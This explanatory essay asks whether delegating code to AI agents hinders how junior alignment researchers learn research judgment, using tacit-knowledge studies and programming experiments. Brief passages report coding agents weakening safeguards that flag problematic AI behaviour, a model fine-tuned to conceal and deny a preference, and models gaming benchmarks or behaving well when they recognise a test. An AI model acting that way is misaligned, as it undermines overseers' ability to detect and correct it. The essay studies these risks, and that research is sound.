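# How delegating code to AI affects what junior alignment researchers learn

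## The worry and the assumptions behind it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Some of the work is mathematical or philosophical, but much of it is experimental. A researcher trains or modifies a language model, runs it on a set of inputs and measures what comes out. Until recently, newcomers learned to do this by writing the code themselves, often badly, and spending days finding out why it failed. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, can now do most of this work, so a newcomer can finish a first project without having debugged anything by hand.

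The worry is that junior researchers who delegate tedious coding work to AI also lose what they would have learned from it. If people learn to tell a good experiment from a bad one by struggling with experiments, those who delegate that work may never learn to do so, and they will lack this skill when judging the work of AI systems has become most of the job. But it is at least as natural to think that a beginner freed from debugging can run more experiments, see more results and learn faster.

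### A week's experiment

Suppose a junior researcher wants to know whether they can detect when a model is hiding something. Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model is hiding anything, so the researcher makes one with a known secret. They download a small open model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a few thousand examples that teach it to recommend one invented brand of painkiller whenever a user mentions a headache and to deny this preference when asked. Then the researcher builds a detector called a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer and predicts from them whether the answer conceals something.

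The researcher spends Monday choosing the question, which is judgment. They decide why to use a probe when they could just question the model, and whether an invented secret is enough like a real one to be worth a week of work. Tuesday is implementation, meaning writing, running and debugging the experiment's code. The researcher writes a script to generate the examples, starts the fine-tuning, finds that the model now recommends the painkiller even to people asking about pasta, and fixes the data. On Wednesday they check that the model learned the secret, and it mentions the brand in nine out of ten conversations about headaches. Running that check is implementation, but deciding that nine out of ten is good enough is judgment. On Thursday they train the probe, which is also implementation, and it separates concealing answers from honest ones with 97% accuracy.

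The researcher spends Friday working out what the 97% means. The probe may work. But if every concealing answer in the data was about painkillers and every honest one was about something else, the probe may have learned to recognise the subject of painkillers instead. A simple control is to run the same probe on the original model, which has no secret. If it flags the painkiller answers there too, it was probably never detecting concealment. The hard part is thinking of this control, since an agent could write the few lines of code in a minute.

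Researchers call the ability to make such choices research taste. The term here means the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem, experiment or anomaly to pursue, which is close to how the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses it. Taste and implementation affect each other in the painkiller experiment, even though one could mark each hour of the week as one or the other. A person who wrote Tuesday's script would probably remember on Friday that all the concealing examples were about painkillers, while a person who asked an agent for "a dataset of honest and concealing answers" might never have known. But the second person could have read fifty examples from the file, which takes ten minutes and no programming. Much of the disagreement about delegation is over whether the useful knowledge comes from writing the code or only from looking closely at what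 it produced.

### How much agents already do

The best figures on delegation come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. It divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. By August, researchers were using agents in all six. Their use of agents to write research code, provide technical help and monitor training runs was still growing, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

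In November, a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, so it doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

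Most steps of the painkiller experiment would take a person a few hours or less, so delegation on this scale already covers much of a first project. The agent succeeded without help in 46% of cases. In the rest, it failed or a person had to step in. An experienced researcher can often tell which group a result belongs to. OpenAI's figures do not show whether a beginner can, because they describe the staff of a leading laboratory, including managers and infrastructure engineers.

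The figures also don't support a neat division in which machines do the implementation and people keep the judgment. Agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, which resembles oversight, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users, which is implementation. An evaluation from June fits the division better. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The painkiller researcher risks this kind of mistake on Friday. Newer models have been released since, and the weakness may not last.

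According to OpenAI's September report, several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. This change is more directly relevant to learning than the report's success rates are. OpenAI sees it as removing a bottleneck, which it surely does, but it also gives less experienced people fewer chances to watch a more experienced colleague work out what went wrong.

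### Four assumptions

Stated as an argument, the worry needs four assumptions:

1. People learn research taste by doing research.
2. Implementation is a necessary part of that doing.
3. Delegation takes implementation away from newcomers and does not replace what it taught them.
4. Overseeing AI systems later will require the taste that those newcomers failed to acquire.

The argument fails if any of these four assumptions is false. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. In practice, each assumption can be partly true. Implementation might teach a fifth of what a researcher needs to know, or most of it, and the worry is more serious the more it teaches.

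The claim that people learn taste by doing applies an old idea about skill in general. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can recognize a face among thousands but can't explain how. In research, tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. The difference between "has not" and "cannot" matters a great deal for beginners. If senior researchers have just never written down "try your probe on a model with no secret", somebody can write it down and beginners can read it on their first day. If the knowledge can't be fully written down, beginners may have to pick it up through practice, probably next to someone who already has it. The history of laser building offers a test, because it lets us compare laboratories that had only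 written instructions with laboratories that had more.

Even if researchers develop taste by doing research, that need not include writing code. Hardly anyone in machine learning now derives gradients by hand or writes their own matrix multiplication, because software libraries do it, and few people think the field's judgment has suffered. Perhaps researchers can stop writing fine-tuning scripts too. But a library performs the same operation every time, whereas an agent asked for a dataset makes new choices about what goes into it, and in the painkiller experiment one of those choices determined what the result meant. The training programmes ARENA and BlueDot have reached opposite conclusions about whether beginners should still write such code themselves.

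The case for speed is strongest against the assumption about delegation. People learn by making decisions and finding out how they turned out. When debugging, they can change a line, run the code and see the result right away. When choosing a problem, they may wait months for the result, which is one reason taste in problems develops so slowly. If an agent cuts a project from twelve weeks to three, a beginner sees the outcomes of about seventeen choices of problem in a year instead of four. By that calculation, delegation replaces the feedback it takes away with a scarcer kind. But this depends on the beginner reading the outcomes correctly. A beginner who recorded seventeen probes that detect painkillers as successes would learn the wrong lesson each time. Experiments on people learning to program test how having an assistant do the work affects understanding, and robotic surgery shows what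 happens to trainees when an expert no longer needs their physical help.

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, is easily confused with never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the practice. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a Perspective article in *Nature Medicine* that applies the second term to medical trainees who rely on AI in their formative years and never build the reasoning that independent practice requires. The Perspective adds a third term, mis-skilling, for trainees who accept an AI system's error and remember it as fact. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence from medical training and argues from learning theory and early signs outside the clinic.

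The worry about junior alignment researchers is never-skilling, meaning that they never acquire a skill in the first place. Much of the evidence from fields that automated earlier, such as endoscopy and aviation, concerns people who were already skilled, so it applies imperfectly to beginners. A doctor who gets worse has an earlier record to compare with and some memory of what competent work felt like. A beginner who never learned has neither, and so may be slower to notice that anything is missing.

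Oversight means judging whether an AI system's work and behaviour are correct and safe, and acting on that judgment. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising an AI system takes skills that people may lose by using it. The need for supervision is real. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reported. But not every overseer necessarily needs research taste. Automated monitors might catch such changes, a small number of experts might be enough, or AI systems might develop better taste than the people checking them, though it would be unclear how anyone could know.

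### What an overseer has to judge

There is no settled test yet for whether an AI system is safe. If there were, a careful person with a manual could do the oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

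Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of what an overseer has to work with instead. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing something other than what their developers intend. One of its main claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through their behaviour and has so far gone undetected. Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models went through, and the results of an alignment assessment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

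The stronger conclusion can follow from the weaker ones if the four lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. If one cause could undermine several of them at once, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem. One such cause might be that the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves well because of it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. As with the probe, the result is reassuring, but somebody has to think of the mundane alternative explanation for it.

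In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They rejected much of Anthropic's argument, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Limited capability will also stop being a reason to think the risk is low as the models improve.

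The review was light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. It is still a fair example of the work that today's newcomers may have to do in a few years, with more capable models and higher stakes. The reviewers read a document and judged whether its evidence was strong enough to support Anthropic's conclusions, which they could do without writing code. The review does not show where such judgment comes from, or whether someone who had never watched an experiment of their own go wrong could have done the same.

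## How research judgment is learned: laser builders and an interpretability mentor

In 1970, the sociologist Harry Collins found a good test of whether written instructions can replace contact with people who already have a skill. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was looking for a subject for his master's thesis at the University of Essex, wandered around its laboratories and wrote about a group trying to copy a new type of laser.

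The device was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric-pressure) laser. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas, but at high pressure the current tends to jump across in an arc. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The laboratory kept the device secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

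Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied other laboratories' attempts to build the laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven in Britain that had built one or were building one, interviewed their members and toured their equipment. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Although much had been written about the laser by then, nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

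One reason was that the laboratories were competing, so people held things back. One scientist claimed always to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But even people who wanted to help could not explain everything, because they did not know which parts of their own laser mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

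Contact often failed too. People came home from a visit, built a laser that did not work and had to visit again. Interviewees also described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are the part of the study most relevant to delegation. A researcher who has an agent run an experiment also has all the particulars, usually in a fuller record than any physicist kept in 1971, and may still be unable to teach the next person.

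It also matters what the laboratories wanted the laser for. Three of the seven British laboratories mainly needed a beam for other experiments, and one British laboratory bought a finished laser after failing to build its own. A physicist who wants to heat a plasma can probably buy a laser and lose little. Buying is riskier if building a laser also teaches people when its beam will give misleading results. The case for writing one's own fine-tuning scripts depends on a similar claim about what researchers learn by writing them.

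Collins chose the case to illustrate an argument he already believed, and he acknowledges that it is probably "untypically suitable" because the field was new and the work was experimental. The failure of the articles available in 1971 also doesn't show that a better article would have failed. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory's members began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins published before anyone knew whether the laboratory had succeeded.

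### A measurement that only Moscow could make

In a later study, Collins could watch physicists pass the knowledge on. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly it stops ringing after it is struck. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q, because such mirrors add less noise. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Some in the West doubted the Russian figures.

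In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally managed the measurement. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration dies away. The thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air all drain energy from the crystal and lower the reading.

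Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, tried twenty ways of suspending it and reached about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists believed him because they had worked beside him, though the same explanation from a stranger would have sounded like an excuse. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

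Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group sounds trivial once someone has said it. He pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as they did, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and used fine Chinese silk instead of their steel piano wire. The thread needed a little grease, so he sometimes ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. His group used to accept a reading after getting it several times in a morning, while Checkhov would spend days changing small things before he believed one.

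Braginsky and two colleagues had published some of this in a 1985 book. They wrote that a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a diagram with a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has endless details, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones, so the expert does not realise what needs explaining and the learner does not know what to ask.

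The Glasgow physicists learned a good deal of this by watching. That gives delegation some support, because a beginner can watch an agent too. But the physicists had already spent a long time failing at the measurement, so they knew what to look for, and they went on to do it themselves. Personal contact wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently.

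Checkhov's patience would be risky in the painkiller experiment. Mistakes in measuring Q nearly always make the result too low, so it is sensible to keep adjusting the apparatus until the result rises. But mistakes in training a probe often make its accuracy look too high, so a researcher who kept adjusting the probe until its accuracy rose might only be making it better at detecting painkillers. Good judgment includes knowing whether mistakes in a given kind of experiment tend to make the result too high or too low.

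Laser builders also knew what success looked like. When scientists disagree about the right result, they cannot use the result to decide who did the experiment properly, a problem Collins calls the "experimenters' regress." Researchers who look for hidden goals in models often face this problem, unless they planted the goal themselves.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge survive when the apparatus is text

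Collins later decided that he had been mixing up three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he separates in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is knowledge that people could describe, but nobody has made the effort or they are keeping it secret. Somatic knowledge is what a person's body can do without the person being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes from belonging to a group, such as a sense of what the group will accept.

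In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins adds that much of the laser builders' knowledge was relational. He thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, as far as we can foresee. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who can easily mistake a tip nobody has written down for knowledge that can't be made explicit.

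Machine learning research involves almost no somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body. A beginner who has another researcher's code, data and model can usually run the same experiment, apart from small differences in hardware or software versions. By contrast, one British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working TEA laser, could not make it work and gave up. Such failures are less common when copying files. So the most intuitive argument for hands-on work, that the skill is partly in the hands, has little force in machine learning.

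Relational knowledge is common in machine learning. A paper may report the one training setup that worked and leave out the eleven that failed, or not mention that its authors privately distrust one of the graphs. Agents could make some of this easier to pass on, because they can record every command they run, including the failures that people rarely write up. Collins wanted physicists to publish something similar, for example that a first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, so that others would know how long to persist. But a log with ten thousand lines recreates the problem of the pork fat, because nothing makes the crucial line stand out.

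Collective knowledge in alignment research includes what counts as a convincing result, such as whether it is enough to run the probe on the original model or whether the researcher should also test it on a secret that nobody planted. These standards change as researchers find out which methods fail. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable is collective knowledge. If research taste is partly like this, beginners acquire it by arguing with other researchers and having their results criticised. They do not get this from debugging a script alone or spending the day alone with an agent.

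Philosophers and sociologists dispute Collins's categories. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that the way people come to understand one another can explain the same abilities without any knowledge that belongs to a collective. This makes little difference to beginners, who have to learn from other people on either view. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks the relational kind deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because the line between tacit and explicit is ambiguous there. The relational kind probably also offers most of the practical gains in machine learning.

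### Taste as a trained intuition

Neel Nanda's 2025 account of research taste also covers how researchers choose a problem, which the laser builders had already done. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, and had supervised more than twenty papers when he wrote the account. He thinks talent plays a role but people mostly learn taste. He compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts with bad settings and improves as it trains on many varied examples. For a researcher, the examples are research decisions and how they turned out.

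Taste, in this account, includes intuition, the quick feeling that a result is exciting or that an idea will lead nowhere. It also includes a conceptual framework, which is explicit knowledge of how models work and what each technique can reveal. In the painkiller experiment, intuition would make a researcher suspicious of a result as good as 97%, and the framework would include the fact that a probe can use any difference between two sets of examples. Researchers also need a strategic picture of which problems matter and what others have already tried.

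The last ingredient is conviction, the confidence that keeps someone going when experiments fail. Nanda warns that most people acquire it long before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. He has often mentored people who were too attached to a flawed idea, and he finds that seeing some of their exciting ideas fail helps them.

The comparison with training a network applies mainly to intuition. Nanda thinks the framework and the strategic picture are easier to learn from papers and conversations, and that conviction depends more on personality. This somewhat limits the worry about delegation, since a beginner who never debugs anything can still learn what a probe does by reading and asking questions.

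Intuition improves fastest when researchers soon learn how their decisions turned out. They get feedback on the design of an experiment or their reading of a plot almost as quickly as they do when debugging, but feedback on their choice of problem takes much longer. Nanda therefore expects them to develop tactical taste, the judgment behind single experiments, well before strategic taste, the judgment behind whole projects. He advises them to master coding, running experiments, analysing data and explaining simple results first, and to rely on a mentor for the choice of problem in the meantime.

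Nanda thinks mentors may speed up this learning more than anything else, and calls their answers "supervised data". In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer attached. A researcher working alone is closer to reinforcement learning, where the learner tries things and finds out much later whether they worked. Nanda recommends guessing what the mentor will say before asking, and working out the reason whenever the guess is wrong. Researchers can also practise on papers by predicting the results before reading them, although published papers are a biased sample.

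Nanda is describing his own experience as a successful mentor and offers no measurements. Collins's studies support him on the value of contact, but they also suggest a weakness in the idea of supervised data, because a mentor can only answer the questions a student brings. Checkhov probably did not know that his habits with the vacuum pump were worth mentioning, and the Glasgow physicists would not have thought to ask about them. Similarly, if an agent made all the concealing examples about painkillers and the student never noticed that this was a decision, it will not come up at the student's weekly meeting with the mentor. Mentors who look through the data with their students would catch more of these cases than mentors who only discuss results.

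### Can anyone learn to choose problems?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when expert intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well, such as fire commanders, who often take the first plausible option without comparing it to others. Much of Kahneman's work had shown how often intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

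They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory. It develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can notice predict what will happen, and the person must learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. How confident people feel is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

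One of their examples is about nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell when a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used what they found to create a training programme for new nurses. So the nurses' intuition turned out to be largely relational, in Collins's sense. Somebody could interview experienced alignment researchers in the same way, asking when they first suspected a particular result and why.

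Debugging meets both conditions about as well as anything in research, while interpreting an experiment meets them less well. An experiment's feedback is rapid but not unequivocal, because a score of 97% looks like a success whether or not the probe detects concealment.

Choosing research problems is much harder to learn from experience. Someone who chooses two problems a year sees twenty outcomes in ten years, and each depends on the problem, luck and execution. They never see what would have happened with the problems they turned down. The models also change, so a sign of a promising problem five years ago may mean little now. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task itself is impossible.

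Research problems are probably not as bad as that. An experienced researcher can often see in advance that an experiment could not distinguish two explanations, or that it would take ten times the available computing power. These are judgments about feasibility, and researchers get reasonably good feedback on them. Judging whether solving a problem will make some future AI system safer is much harder, and looks more like political forecasting. A senior researcher may have excellent taste about feasibility but not much about safety impact, and a student who copies both will not be able to tell them apart. Nanda describes his own hit rate as decent, but gives no count.

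Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients. A milder version of this can happen in research. An idea that a respected mentor likes attracts good students, computing time and attention, so it is more likely to succeed whether or not it was the best idea available. A student who learns to predict the mentor's answers would then see those predictions confirmed.

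Their paper's idea of "fractionated expertise", or skill at some parts of a job but not others, fits Nanda's account most closely. Finance professionals and psychotherapists may get good feedback on short-term tasks, become justifiably confident about them, and then carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A researcher who can debug anything and design clean experiments might feel just as sure about which problems matter, with much less reason. Nanda is more optimistic. He thinks getting better at one part of taste often helps with the others, for instance by improving the concepts a person thinks with. Both could be right, since someone can become slightly better at choosing problems and much more confident about it.

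A few techniques let researchers get some criticism before they know the outcome. In Klein's premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. A beginner could do this before giving an agent its instructions, and might write, "The probe only learned the topic."

### What counts as practice

If intuition needs long practice, it matters what kind and how much. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues gave the best-known answer in 1993, when they compared violinists and pianists at different levels. The most accomplished had practised alone for about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished groups. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. They distinguished deliberate practice, designed specifically to improve performance, from work,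 which people do for external rewards, and from play.

Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, think the claim is far too strong. Their meta-analysis of 88 studies found that deliberate practice explained 14% of the differences in performance overall. The share was highest in games (24%), music (23%) and sports (20%), and much lower in education (5%) and the professions (1%). Chess players in one study reported needing anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours of practice to reach master level. The original violin study looks unusually favourable to the claim. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which replicated that study, puts its correlation between practice and performance at 0.70, compared with an average of 0.48 across music studies. Squaring these correlations gives 49% and 23% of the differences explained.

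Ericsson and Harwell replied in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that the meta-analysis had counted activities that did not meet the original definition of deliberate practice. Ericsson's later reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, reports that when they kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained more than 50% of the differences after a correction for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including some he had earlier cited as evidence for his own view. He had also been inconsistent about whether a teacher has to design the practice. The critics seem to have the better argument, since a theory is hard to test if its defenders can drop studies they once relied on.

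Both sides' percentages describe differences between people, however, not how much a beginner loses by not practising. If everyone in a profession has practised a great deal, differences in hours will explain little about who is best, even if nobody could do the job without practice. Hambrick and colleagues themselves say that training can produce massive improvements within one person, and mention a student who went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours. So the 1% figure for professions doesn't show that someone can do without practice.

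Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice is more useful here than his effect sizes. By that definition, most debugging is work rather than deliberate practice, because people do it to get the experiment running. Fixing a broken installation, for example, is not an exercise designed to improve a beginner's judgment. A programme based on deliberate practice would give beginners datasets with planted flaws, ask them to predict what a probe would learn from each, and tell them immediately whether they were right. Agents could easily produce such exercises, and beginners could do them in some of the time that agents save.

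### Two conclusions from one account

Nothing Nanda wrote about taste settles whether beginners should write their own code or stop doing so as soon as possible.

On the first view, beginners get their training from coding. Running and debugging small experiments comes closer than anything else in research to the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe for building trustworthy intuition. With each bug, researchers discover within hours that they believed something false about the experiment. Somebody who worked out from the data why the painkiller model mentioned its brand in conversations about pasta would have learned how easily the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the intended subject, and would suspect this sooner next time. Nanda puts coding among the skills to master first. If an agent takes over the work with short feedback loops, the beginner is left with the work with long ones,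 which is the hardest to learn from.

On the second view, researchers learn little judgment from coding itself. Their intuition improves as they see the outcomes of more research decisions, and an afternoon spent fixing incompatible software versions doesn't show them whether the experiment was a good idea. Nanda gave his advice in 2025, when agents could do much less of the coding, so its order may reflect what research required then. He also thinks that mentors speed up learning more than anything else, which suggests that much of a beginner's training data need not come from their own work. If agents let a beginner finish four times as many projects, the beginner would probably get much more of that data.

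The disagreement is partly about whether bugs carry information about the research question. Some do, like the pasta bug, but the software version problems didn't. Ideally, researchers would delegate only the uninformative bugs, but nobody knows which kind a bug is until somebody has found the cause. If an agent fixes both kinds without comment, a beginner misses what the informative ones could teach. If it reports the pasta bug and explains what it changed in the data, a beginner who reads the report and looks at the examples still learns much of the lesson. How much they learn is an empirical question, close to what researchers have tested with people learning to program.

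Agents also shorten some feedback loops more than others. They reduce the wait for a numerical result, but do less to reduce the wait for evidence that the problem was worth choosing, because that evidence depends partly on whether other people can build on the result and whether it still holds for newer models. A beginner who delegates would therefore see many more quick but ambiguous results like the 97%, and would need help to interpret them.

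That help mostly comes from mentors, whose time does not grow with the number of experiments. After the TEA laser became public, one of its inventors told Collins that development had stopped for a year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. He calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles. A mentor whose students each finish a project every three weeks will have four times as many results to check.

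## Experiments on learning to program with an AI assistant

What people learn from AI-written code is easier to measure in programming than in research, because experimenters can set everyone the same task, let a random half use AI and test them all afterwards. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers who had more than a year's experience of Python but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on one job while another is waiting, for instance for a file to download.

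Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but the instructions were to work as fast as they could.

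Participants could not use AI during the quiz. Those who had used the assistant earlier scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), so a typical hand-coder did better than roughly three in four of those who had used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% lower score. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow, reports averages of 50% for the assistant group and 67% for the hand-coders. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is nearer 15.

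The assistant didn't clearly save time. Its users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391), and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But all of the assistant's users completed the second task, while four of the 26 participants who coded by hand ran out of time.

In the last pilot study, with 20 people, the assistant saved a significant amount of time. Several people coding by hand got stuck on ordinary Python, such as how to format a string, which had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about Python syntax for the main experiment, which removed many of these problems. Most of the time saving then disappeared, but people who used the assistant still scored lower on the quiz. The pilot was too small to prove much, but the change is consistent with the distinction between bugs that teach something and bugs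 that don't.

The median hand-coder ran into three errors and the median assistant user into one. Many errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as a warning that the program had created a job and never waited for it. Hand-coders ran into more of these Trio errors, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the hand-coders learned from solving these errors themselves. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance or vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

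Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding. Assistant users scored lower at every level of experience, though only four people had coded for less than four years. The result is therefore mainly about competent programmers failing to learn something new. It applies fairly well to a new alignment researcher who knows Python and is using an interpretability library for the first time, but less well to someone who has never programmed.

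### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the assistant users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What these people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got code from the assistant, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
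| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Generation-then-comprehension is the most attractive approach for anyone who wants to delegate and still learn. The assistant wrote the code, as it did for the participants who delegated everything. The only visible difference was that these participants then asked questions about the code. They took four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything and scored more than twice as high, but there were only two of them.

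Besides the small numbers, the six patterns of use have a self-selection problem. Shen and Tamkin randomly chose who got the assistant, but the participants chose how to use it. Someone curious about Trio would probably ask conceptual questions and also do well on a quiz, while someone who was lost would paste in error messages and do badly. The assistant might have made no difference to either person's score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which sorts such experiments by what the experimenters randomised, makes the same point, and Anthropic says that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

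Nine people who used the assistant pasted its code into their files, and nine typed it out themselves. These groups were also self-selected. Typing took longer, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz. If writing code by hand teaches beginners anything, it is probably because they have to work out what to write.

### Making people explain the code

To test whether asking about the code helps, an experimenter has to make some people do it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) came close to this with 78 undergraduates and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular tool for building web pages. Each had 90 minutes to build an application in which students enrol in courses.

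A third of the participants coded by hand. Another third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside the code editor, where one click merged its code into their files. The remaining third used the same model with an added step that Sankaranarayanan calls an Explanation Gate.

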